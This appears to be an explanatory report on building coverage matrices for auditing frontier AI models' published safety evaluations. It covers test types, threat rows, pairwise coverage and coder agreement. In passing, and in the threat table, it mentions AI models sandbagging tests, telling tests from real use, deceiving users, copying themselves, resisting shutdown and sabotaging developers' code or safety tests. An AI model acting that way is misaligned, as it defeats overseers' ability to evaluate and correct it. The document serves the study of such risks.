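# Coverage Matrices for Frontier Model Evaluations: Finding Where Published Evidence Is Thin or Missing

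## What evaluation reports contain and what a coverage matrix adds

A coverage matrix is a table that shows which dangers of an AI model have published test results and which have none. Its dimensions are the harms the model might cause, the abilities each harm requires, the settings in which people use the model, and the effort testers put into eliciting those abilities. Each cell holds the published evidence, if any, for one combination. An auditor fills in the table from AI developers' published reports on their own models and from outside evaluators' reports.

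Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That variety makes them hard to test. A tester can use a few thousand photographs to check a program that detects smiles. But a frontier model may draft a letter, answer a question about viruses and run commands on a server within the same hour, and no test programme covers every possible failure in every setting. Such gaps matter in practice, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

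### From model cards to system cards

Evaluation reports began as model cards, which were much shorter. Mitchell and colleagues' *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed "short documents" to accompany trained models, with test results broken down by conditions and by groups such as race, sex or skin type. Its two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives the intended length as a page or two. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), the original card had nine sections, including basic details of the model, its intended use, the metrics, the results and the data behind them, ethical considerations, and caveats. The sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), which cites an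 analysis of many cards by Liang and colleagues.

Frontier developers now publish a system card (sometimes still called a model card or model report) with each major release, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a contents list that runs to page 210 and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, cyber, safeguards and harmlessness, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare, and general capabilities. According to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card for those earlier models was 319 pages long, and the reviewer, who regularly reads these documents, skipped parts of it. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about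 30,700 words each.

The cards' length is a bigger problem because they don't share a common structure. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful, and that two developers who report the same benchmark may have run it with different tools or settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings under the company's own Preparedness Framework: "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below "High" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has headings for users under 18, respecting warnings and a broken search tool. Anthropic's September card has no such headings in its contents list, but it has a whole chapter on model welfare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of these cards, called the GPT-5.6 card a light read and remarks in *GPT-5.6* that a lot of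 what appears in an Anthropic card is missing from an OpenAI one, which is only apparent to someone who has read both.

### Four kinds of test

The sections on dangerous abilities rely on four main kinds of test, which differ considerably in cost and in what a reader can conclude from them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers, estimates that an assessment made up mostly of automated benchmarks takes days. It also warns that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real harm. For example, a model that outscores virologists on a written test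 may not be able to coach a beginner through laboratory work.

In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0, so the result depends quite heavily on which specialists do the rating.

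A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary online resources, set both the same task, and compare success rates. The Frontier Model Forum considers simulations of this kind the most direct measure of risk widely available. They are also extremely expensive, and the set-up removes obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory. Not every exercise with human participants is an uplift study. Anthropic's card describes a tabletop exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. It compared plant pathologists with general microbiologists, and had no group working without the model. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model, but this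 is only their opinion of how a control group would have done. The successor models went through similar exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes figures showing that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

An agent test gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work through many steps. Anthropic ran two long virology tasks of this type, each covering the end-to-end design of a process for acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable result. These scores measure the model together with its tools, and different tools might well have produced different scores.

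### What a result depends on

Two results under the same heading can measure different properties. Capability is what a model can do when pushed, as in the virology score above. Propensity is what a model tends to do under given conditions. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it goes along with instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. This is a finding about propensity, since any language model can produce a false sentence. Both properties have become harder to measure because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

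Elicitation is testers' work to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Anthropic's red teamers, for instance, generally had a version with extended thinking, web search and research tools. A low score from a bare model with one attempt per question would be much weaker evidence. Even thorough elicitation goes out of date because outsiders keep finding better techniques after release, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time.

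The safeguard state of a test is whether refusal training, filters and monitors were on or off. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Several of the biology scores come from a "helpful-only" version used for testing, which has no safeguards. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but the scores don't show whether a stranger with an ordinary Fable account could get the same help.

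The last term is deployment context, the setting in which a model is used. This report refers to five settings: chat, tool use through an API (the interface by which other software calls the model), an autonomous agent with network access, internal use by the developer, and released weights that anybody can download and run. Context can change results even when the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, places standing text called a system prompt before each conversation, and safety instructions in that prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A reader cannot assume the same improvement when a business calls the model through the API with its own prompt.

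### What a reader fails to notice

Anthropic's September card shows how easily readers can miss a gap. In the contents list, the cyber section has a heading for testing the robustness of safeguards, with one part on internal tests and another on external ones. The chemical and biological evaluations take up sixteen pages but have no matching heading. Anthropic does name its protections there, including real-time classifiers (programs that screen the model's traffic), access controls and a bug bounty. But a reader who wants to know how well the biological classifiers stand up to a determined user must search the rest of the card, and then the separate Risk Report, where Anthropic discusses its mitigations at length. Few readers will think to ask, because sixteen pages of results give the impression that biology has been covered.

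With a matrix, the question comes up automatically because the auditor lists the combinations before opening the card. The example below crosses three threats with three contexts for an invented model. Each cell contains an evidence grade from 0 (nothing found) to 3 (a result that a reader can interpret).

| Threat | Chat | Agent with network access | Internal use by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
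| Outside novice makes a known pathogen | 3: expert ratings, with rubric and model version | 0 | Not applicable |
| Cyberattack on a company network | 2: a score, with no account of the tools allowed | 3: agent test, with tools and attempts described | 0 |
| Outside operator runs an influence campaign | 1: "we tested for this" | 0 | Not applicable |

Two of the nine cells do not apply because outsiders have no access to the developer's internal systems. Three of the remaining seven are empty. The developer could truthfully write that it had tested for biological, cyber and influence risks, but the public would still have no results on what the model does for a would-be poisoner or propagandist when the model can act on the network by itself.

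Cells with a 1 or a 2 are thin, meaning that some evidence exists but includes too little about results or methods to support a conclusion. A published score can leave a question just as open. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign as an agent, the helpful-only version scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models) and its targets were simulated people.

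The toy table also leaves out two of the four axes, capability and elicitation effort. With three capabilities for each threat and three levels of elicitation effort, the table would have 81 cells instead of nine.

### Evidence gap maps

Medicine and international development had this problem first, with thousands of studies and no overview of the gaps. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, trace the earliest evidence maps to 2003. That year, a research centre at Yale devised a nine-step mapping procedure for complementary medicine, and a British education centre mapped research on students' personal development planning. A matrix of policing research followed in 2005. In 2010 the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and collects studies of development programmes, produced its first "Evidence Gap Map", on how agricultural programmes affect health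 and nutrition.

An evidence gap map is a grid with interventions as rows and outcomes as columns (3ie, *How to use evidence gap maps*, 2024). Studies of how school meals affect attendance, for example, would share one cell. Most of the work is finding the studies. For a map of food systems research, Storhaug et al. (2022) searched 17 academic databases and 31 specialist repositories, and ended with 1,838 impact evaluations and 178 systematic reviews. The studies were spread very unevenly across the map, with more than 100 evaluations for each of the most popular interventions. The method is still in use, and 3ie's *Evidence gap maps* includes a 2026 map on vocational training.

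Coverage matrices can adopt two rules from evidence maps. The first is to fix the search protocol in advance and publish it, which Saran and White include in their definition. The second is to read the map as a record of what evidence exists, since it commonly leaves out what that evidence says. In Saran and White's experience, the people who commission maps often misunderstand this. Readers of a coverage matrix could easily make the same mistake by taking a grade of 3 as a sign that the model is safe, when the cell may hold excellent evidence that it is dangerous.

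The analogy has limits. The studies in a development map usually come from many research teams, whereas Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card itself. School meals also stay roughly the same from one study to the next, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about ten weeks.

### What an empty cell can mean

A blank in the table has four possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

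A result may be missing because nobody ran the test. Anthropic states that it may skip labor-intensive methods such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Developers can have worse reasons than this, but the gap exists whether or not the reason is good.

A cell may also be empty because the developer ran the test but did not publish the result. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, but unless it notes otherwise, the system card gives results for the final ones. The public version of its August 2026 Risk Report is redacted. An outsider cannot tell whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test, so an auditor who writes "not tested" in an empty cell is guessing.

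The result may also be public, but in a document the auditor did not check. Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports on different schedules, and outside evaluators may publish their own reports. For the biological classifiers above, an audit of the system card alone could record a gap that the Risk Report fills. The accurate entry for a blank is therefore "no published result found", with the documents searched and the date.

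Finally, the combination may not apply. A model whose weights stay on the developer's servers has no released-weights context to test, so the auditor should mark those cells as not applicable and not count them as empty. This takes judgment, because an auditor can wrongly mark a cell as not applicable when evidence is in fact missing. For example, Anthropic lists security against theft of the weights among its protections for biological risk. If the threats an auditor considers include a thief who runs the stolen model without its filters, the released-weights cell does apply and needs evidence.

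## Choosing the threats, capabilities and deployment contexts to cross

A matrix can only show gaps in the rows it has. If the auditor leaves out theft of the model's weights, the matrix will have no empty cell for that threat and will look more complete than it is. The auditor should therefore choose the threats before reading any results, and shouldn't take them only from the document under audit. Regulations, developers' safety frameworks and research on social impact all contain lists to draw from, but these lists serve different purposes and none is enough alone.

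### Where to find the rows

The most detailed list comes from the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. The Code's final text on these risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Providers must always assess these four and look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. An appendix adds 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances" and other sources of risk, such as access to tools, the release strategy and how easily an attacker can remove the guardrails. Second-hand lists can differ from this text, so they are worth checking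 against it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 capabilities and nine propensities, and its list lacks the capability to infringe fundamental rights.

The Code already separates risks, capabilities and affordances, as a matrix needs to, but many of the items overlap. One long agent test could count towards autonomous operation, long-horizon planning and tool use, which the appendix lists as separate capabilities. Crossing all the Code's risks, capabilities and affordances would give 4 × 14 × 13 = 728 cells, even without elicitation. The Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, so a harm that older models cause just as well may not qualify. The 13 affordances are wide-ranging but don't include internal use by the developer.

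Developers' lists are narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be capable of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

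The requirement that OpenAI can measure the capability is the one that creates a problem for an auditor. Risks that fail any of the criteria go into a set of "research categories", which currently holds long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), self-replication, undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. An auditor who copies only the tracked categories will find few empty cells, because tests already exist for those dangers.

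OpenAI also has a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law and adopts the Code's four risks. Harmful manipulation is on that list but is neither a tracked nor a research category in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic states that the policy is not meant to be comprehensive, and covers cyberattacks in a separate chapter of its September system card. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. An auditor who let each developer supply its own rows could not compare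 the developers.

Developers' frameworks devote little space to harms that build up through ordinary use. The Code does give providers examples to consider, including risks to privacy, public mental health, non-discrimination and the environment. Taxonomies of social impact start from these harms. Solaiman and colleagues' *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) separates what a tester can measure in the system itself, such as stereotypes, unequal performance across groups and environmental cost, from effects on people and society, such as changes in work and concentration of authority. A system card published on release day can include evidence on stereotypes but hardly any on the labour market. The taxonomy has no separate headings for sabotage by a model or automated cyberattacks, so it is little help with either.

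A workable set of rows includes one for each of the Code's four risks. It also includes AI research that outruns human oversight, from the developers' frameworks, and harm to people in ordinary use, from the social-impact literature.

### From a threat to a test

"Cyberattack" is too broad a threat to test. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers narrow such a threat by working with experts to write a scenario, finding the bottleneck that currently stops people from carrying it out, and testing whether the model removes that bottleneck. The Code's entry on cyber offence gives a rough sequence of steps: finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), using the exploit in an operation, and scaling up the attack.

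Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small criminal group attacking well-protected companies has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, an 80% chance of turning it into a working exploit, and a 50% chance of then operating inside the network unnoticed for long enough. If all the steps are necessary and the percentages hold whenever the earlier steps succeed, an attack works 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% of the time. A model that makes exploit writing certain to succeed raises the attack's success rate to 5%, while a model that raises the chance of finding a flaw to 50% raises it to 20%. The capability to test is therefore finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, because that step is the bottleneck. A high score on exploit writing would be much less informative about this threat.

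The bottleneck depends on who is attacking. A group that can already find flaws may lack only the staff to attack many companies at once, in which case the relevant capability is running long operations without supervision. A model can meet OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, which would help such a group, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which would help attackers who can't find flaws themselves.

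Bottlenecks also change as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that the Astra model meets the higher "Critical" threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. An auditor of such a model would learn little from another test of flaw-finding, and more from evidence on whether the safeguards hold and what the model does once inside a network.

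In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, testers run a large part of the scenario from end to end and measure how much the model helps. This avoids having to guess which step is the bottleneck, but a single overall score may not show which capability made the difference.

### Assumptions behind the chain

Each link between a threat and a test can fail. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what must be true before a poor test score can count as evidence that a model is safe. They name three assumptions for models that already exist:

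- **Complete threat models.** The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- **Valid proxy tasks.** Success at the test task is necessary for success at the dangerous one, so a model that fails the test can't do the real thing.
- **Adequate elicitation.** The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

The assumption about proxies holds only if the threat requires the ability being tested. A test can resemble the threat, and its scores can rise with real ability, without meeting this condition. In the cyber example, a model that fails to find any unknown flaws could still get an attacker into the network by writing a message that convinces an employee to give up a password. The failed test therefore rules out very little.

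Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can study what human attackers know and do. They are much more doubtful about models acting on their own, which might notice routes that no human considered or underperform on purpose. A matrix has the same weakness, since an auditor can judge a proxy task by reading a card closely, but that reading won't reveal a threat nobody has thought of.

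Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions. Three apply the requirements above to future threats and to "precursor" capabilities, the milder abilities that developers treat as early warnings. The other four are that precursors necessarily come before the dangerous capability, that enough training lies between the two for testers to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Anyone who fills a cell with "this model is well below the threshold, so the next one will be too" relies on all seven.

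The two authors conclude that regulators should make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and should halt development where the justification is inadequate. Their list of assumptions is still useful to readers who think a halt is too drastic. The standard is demanding, and nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, but an auditor can record which threats were left out and why. The assumptions concern only rule-out results, which are offered as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score needs a different argument, because a model may succeed at a proxy and still fail at the real task. OpenAI likewise states in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

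### Six hundred cells, or thirty tests

Suppose the auditor chooses six threats, five capabilities, five deployment contexts and four levels of elicitation effort. These give 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 600 combinations. At one working day each, a single team would need more than two years to test them all, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

Software testers have the same trouble with programs that have many settings. One of their answers is pairwise coverage, which asks only that every pair of values from two different axes appear together in at least one test. The four axes can be paired in six ways:

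| Axes | Pairs of values |
|---|---|
| Threat and capability | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Threat and context | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Threat and elicitation | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Capability and context | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Capability and elicitation | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Context and elicitation | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Total | 149 |

Each test has one value on each axis, so it covers six pairs, only one of which is a pair of threat and capability. There are 30 such pairs, so covering all 149 pairs takes at least 30 tests, more than the 25 suggested by dividing 149 by six.

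Thirty tests are also enough. The first five threats, the capabilities and the contexts are numbered from 0 to 4, and the elicitation levels from 0 to 3. Each of the first 25 tests combines threat *t* and capability *c* with context *t* + *c* and elicitation level *t* + 2*c*, where each sum is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 5. Where this gives level 4, which doesn't exist, any level will do. These tests include every pair that doesn't involve the sixth threat. Five more tests cover the sixth threat's pairs, using each capability and context once and each level at least once.

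This is a large reduction, but 30 tests still leave 570 of the 600 combinations untried. Pairwise coverage suits faults that appear whenever two particular settings meet, but dangerous behaviour in an AI model may need three or four conditions at once. OpenAI's finding about Astra, for instance, combines a threat, a capability and a condition about tools and access. A pairwise set could test flaw-finding for a cyberattack in chat, long-range planning for a cyberattack by an agent, and flaw-finding by an agent in some unrelated scenario. These tests would cover all three pairs without ever testing an agent on finding flaws during a cyberattack. The four axes contain 490 such triples. Each test covers four, so 30 tests cover at most 120. Covering all 490 would take at least 150 tests.

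Auditors can't order tests from a developer, so for them the method works better as a quick check on what others have published. If no test combines influence campaigns with an autonomous agent, that one missing pair leaves 20 combinations of capability and elicitation empty. But finding all 149 pairs would be weak grounds for confidence.

### The working layout

A readable table needs two visible axes. Threats and deployment contexts are the best choice, because they describe who might cause harm and where. Capability doesn't need its own axis, because it follows from the threat once the auditor has found the bottleneck. Elicitation and safeguard state go inside the cell, because they describe how testers ran a particular test, and a weakly elicited result isn't needed for its own sake when a strong one exists.

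Internal use deserves its own column among the deployment contexts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's abilities. Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned models to be most relevant, in the near term, to systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. The column should therefore include the environments where developers train and test models, as well as their employees' everyday use.

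The table below shows what evidence to look for in each cell.

| Threat | Chat | Tool use through an API | Agent with network access | Internal use by the developer | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider makes a chemical or biological weapon | Advice and troubleshooting | Use of scientific software | Planning and acquiring materials over many steps | Not applicable | The same help without filters |
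| Cyberattack, by an outsider or the model itself | Advice and code | Finding flaws in supplied software | Attack from end to end | Attack on the developer's own systems | Attack tools without filters |
| Outsider runs an influence campaign | Persuasion in conversation | Tailored messages in bulk | Running accounts and adjusting tactics | Not applicable | Campaigns without monitoring |
| Humans lose control of the model | Deceiving the user | Misusing the tools supplied | Copying itself or resisting shutdown | Sabotaging code, training or safety tests | Operating where the developer can't stop it |
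| The developer's AI research outruns its oversight | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Automating or greatly speeding up research | Not applicable |
| Members of the public come to harm in ordinary use | Biased answers, harm to vulnerable users | Unfair decisions about applicants | Disclosing private data | Not applicable | Harm from modified copies |

Each of the 30 cells covers 20 of the 600 combinations, so a single grade can hide differences among them. The entry behind each grade should list every capability that matters for the threat, including those with no result. For a hypothetical model, the entry for a cyberattack by an agent might record that the developer tested the model's ability to find flaws with safeguards off, giving it standard security tools and ten attempts per task, and that the search found no published result on staying unnoticed inside a network.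 The row on ordinary use will mostly list propensities, since any capable model *can* give a biased answer and what matters is how often it does.

### When a cell does not apply

The table marks seven of its 30 cells as not applicable, which leaves 23. If the developer never releases the weights, the other five cells in the last column don't apply either, and 18 remain. An auditor who counts theft of the weights as a route to weapons and cyberattacks would put two of those cells back, making 20. With evidence in nine cells, coverage is 50% of 18 cells, 45% of 20, or 30% of all 30 if the auditor forgets to exclude any. Anyone who publishes a coverage percentage should therefore also list the excluded cells.

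A few rules keep the label honest:

- Use it only when the threat, as written, cannot arise in that context, and note the fact on which this depends, such as "outsiders have no access to internal systems". If the auditor adds a malicious employee to the threat model, as Anthropic does in its recommendations for highly automated research, the internal cell for weapons applies after all.
- Don't use it because a harm seems unlikely or the model seems too weak. Both are conclusions that need evidence.
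- Don't use it because testing is difficult or the developer prefers another method. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than tests before it, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Both arguments may be right, but the cells still apply, and the auditor should record the argument beside the blank.
- Decide before searching for results, and log any later change. Otherwise it is tempting to relabel a blank once the search has failed. A new product feature, such as web access in a chat service, is a good reason to reopen a cell.

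### Coarse and fine rows

The same evidence can look ample or thin depending on how finely the auditor divides the rows. OpenAI, for example, prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. If the matrix combines biology and chemistry in one row, a good biology study fills the cell, and the reader may not notice that chemistry has no result of its own.

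Threat models can also differ in who the attacker is. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, while its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists. A study of novices has little bearing on such a team. Suppose the only published evidence is one study of novices using chat for a biological task. The combined row has four applicable cells and evidence in one of them, so coverage is 25%. Splitting the row by weapon type and attacker type gives four rows and 16 cells, and coverage drops to about 6%.

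Dividing the matrix into fine rows can also create false gaps. If an auditor gives each step of a cyberattack its own row, an end-to-end test with a single score seems to belong in none of them, even though the model had to complete every step. It's better to enter the test in each row and note that the score doesn't separate the steps.

Developers also change their own thresholds. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company split its AI research threshold in two in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy again has a single threshold, which a model meets if it can replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. If an auditor's rows followed these changes, gaps would appear and disappear without any new test. It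 is safer to keep the six rows fixed, split one only where the attacker or the bottleneck differs, and report the count both before and after the split.

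## Collecting the reports and assigning each test to a cell

Once the rows and columns are settled, the auditor finds the published tests and assigns each one to a cell. Small choices at this stage can fill or empty a cell without any change in the evidence, so the auditor needs to set the search rules in advance.

### Finding the tests

The audit needs a cut-off date because models and documents change while it is under way. With a model as short-lived as Fable 5.1, a three-month audit without a cut-off could pair one model's system card with outside tests of its successor. Developers also revise their cards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used the latest version available when they read it. It is safer to use the last version before the cut-off and save a copy so that others can check the audit.

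The next step is to list the models. To study how developers report on social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use, Reuel and colleagues combined several public lists, including a transparency index, a leaderboard and a report on AI safety in China, and ended up with 186 releases. An audit of one developer needs a much shorter list, but the auditor still has to say whether it includes smaller models from the same family and specialised versions.

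The developer's own documents come before independent reports because they supply the exact names and versions to search for. Reuel and colleagues collected developers' system cards, technical reports, blog posts and press releases, then used keyword searches to find independent papers and leaderboards. They published the keywords, which makes omissions easier to spot. For example, their terms for the labour behind data and content moderation were "moderation" and "labor", so the search could miss a study of annotators' wages. The first search is rarely complete. Reuel and colleagues had 183 sources from after the models' release in their November 2025 preprint and 248 in the final version.

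Two of their filters suit a study of social impact but would harm an audit of dangerous capabilities. They kept only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search. They also left out the tests that the UK AI Security Institute and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, ran in cooperation with developers, because these mostly concerned subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. Those tests are among the first to look for in the weapons and loss-of-control rows.

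### Versions, duplicates and conflicting scores

A result belongs to the model version tested, which may not be the one in the document's title. Reuel and colleagues counted a new version as a separate release if it had its own release materials, but counted models of different sizes as one release if they came out together. A coverage matrix should list each size separately, because otherwise a small model's poor score could hide the fact that the large one wasn't tested. Versions with different safeguards, such as Fable and Mythos, also need separate entries. Names vary between documents, so the auditor should keep a list of aliases, as the pipeline behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) does automatically.

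An experiment that a developer publishes in a paper, on a web page and on a leaderboard gets one record with three links. Two different scores for the same model on the same benchmark get two records. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and public database for evaluation results, keeps both 63.7 and 48.8 as published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on a general knowledge test. The scores differ because the evaluators used different software to run the test. Picking one or averaging them would hide the disagreement.

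### One record per test

Each record in the *Every Eval Ever* format covers a single evaluation run. It holds the source, the model and how the testers accessed it, the settings, the results and, where available, the individual answers. A coverage matrix needs more fields to place the test in a cell. The record below is for an invented test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Developer's system card, page 41; version of 3 March, copy saved |
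| Evaluator | First party |
| Model | Model A, final snapshot, helpful-only version |
| Test | In-house test, 40 tasks |
| Threat and capability | Cyberattack; finding flaws in software |
| Deployment context | Tool use through an API |
| Elicitation | "Security tools", not named; number of attempts not reported |
| Safeguard state | Off |
| Result | 12 of 40 tasks solved; no margin of error reported |
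| Evidence grade | 2: a result with too little method |
| Coding | Initials of both coders, first judgments, final decision and reason |

"Not reported" is a valid entry, and an auditor who fills the blank with the usual default instead is inventing evidence. The entry will be common. Batzner and colleagues averaged across 31 reporting formats and found that the model's name was always present, but only 27% of records gave the platform that ran it and only 23% gave the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are).

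The test field should include the answer format as well as the name. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used the version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. These results would look contradictory if the record gave only the test's name.

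The auditor then assigns each test to a cell according to what the testers did, regardless of the developer's heading. Suppose a card's chapter on "agentic risk" describes a test in which a model analyses files on an isolated computer. That test belongs under tool use, because the model had no network access. If the card doesn't mention network access, the auditor should put the test under tool use and note the doubt. A test can go into more than one cell only if the testers ran it in each of those settings.

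### Checking the coders

Even with written rules, two careful people will sometimes put the same test in different cells. The usual remedy is double coding, in which two coders work independently and then compare their decisions. Two analysts judged most of the evaluations that Reed and colleagues examined. All three authors then met to resolve the disagreements, a step called adjudication, and settled the few that remained after discussion by majority vote. Coders should save their original answers before this discussion, because agreement reached afterward is weak evidence of how clear the rules were.

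A simple percentage of agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose two people read 100 test reports and decide whether each one tests a model's ability to persuade. Both say yes to 15 and no to 75. Coder A alone says yes to five others, and coder B alone to another five. They agree on 90 reports, or 0.90. But each of them says yes 20% of the time, so random answers at that rate would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

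κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Now suppose the same coders look for tests of self-replication, and each finds them in two reports, with no report in common. They agree on 96 of the 100 reports, which is higher than before. But chance agreement is now 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is about −0.02. The coders agree only on reports where neither found a self-replication test.

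When scores run from 0 to 3, small disagreements should count less than large ones. Reuel and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can weight disagreements by size and handle changing pairs of coders. On 390 items that two people scored independently, alpha was 0.75 for reports issued with a model and 0.83 for later ones. The coders gave the same score on 85.4% of the items and differed by more than one point on only 15. In the earlier preprint, Reuel and colleagues said they had not calculated formal agreement, so readers could not judge how much the scores depended on who assigned them.

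As a last check, the auditor shows the results to the developer before publication. Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a summary with the reasons for every judgment, and considered any objections before finalising the assessment. A developer is well placed to point out a document the auditor missed or a version the auditor confused with another. It also wants to look good, so the auditor should set a deadline and log every change. If the developer says it ran a test but won't publish the result, the cell stays empty, with a note.

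### The case of Bench-2-CoP

Prandi and colleagues tried this kind of mapping on a much larger scale, to find out how well common benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. They listed 23 widely used tests from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five to analyze. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether questions written by experts would do better. The six benchmarks together had 194,955 questions.

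Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label the questions because there were too many to read by hand. They gave it a list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities, and instructed it to assign a label if a question tested the attribute directly, required it for a correct answer, or was mainly about it. To check the model's labels, five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions after a two-hour session to agree on interpretations. Prandi and colleagues compared three models' labels with the researchers' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

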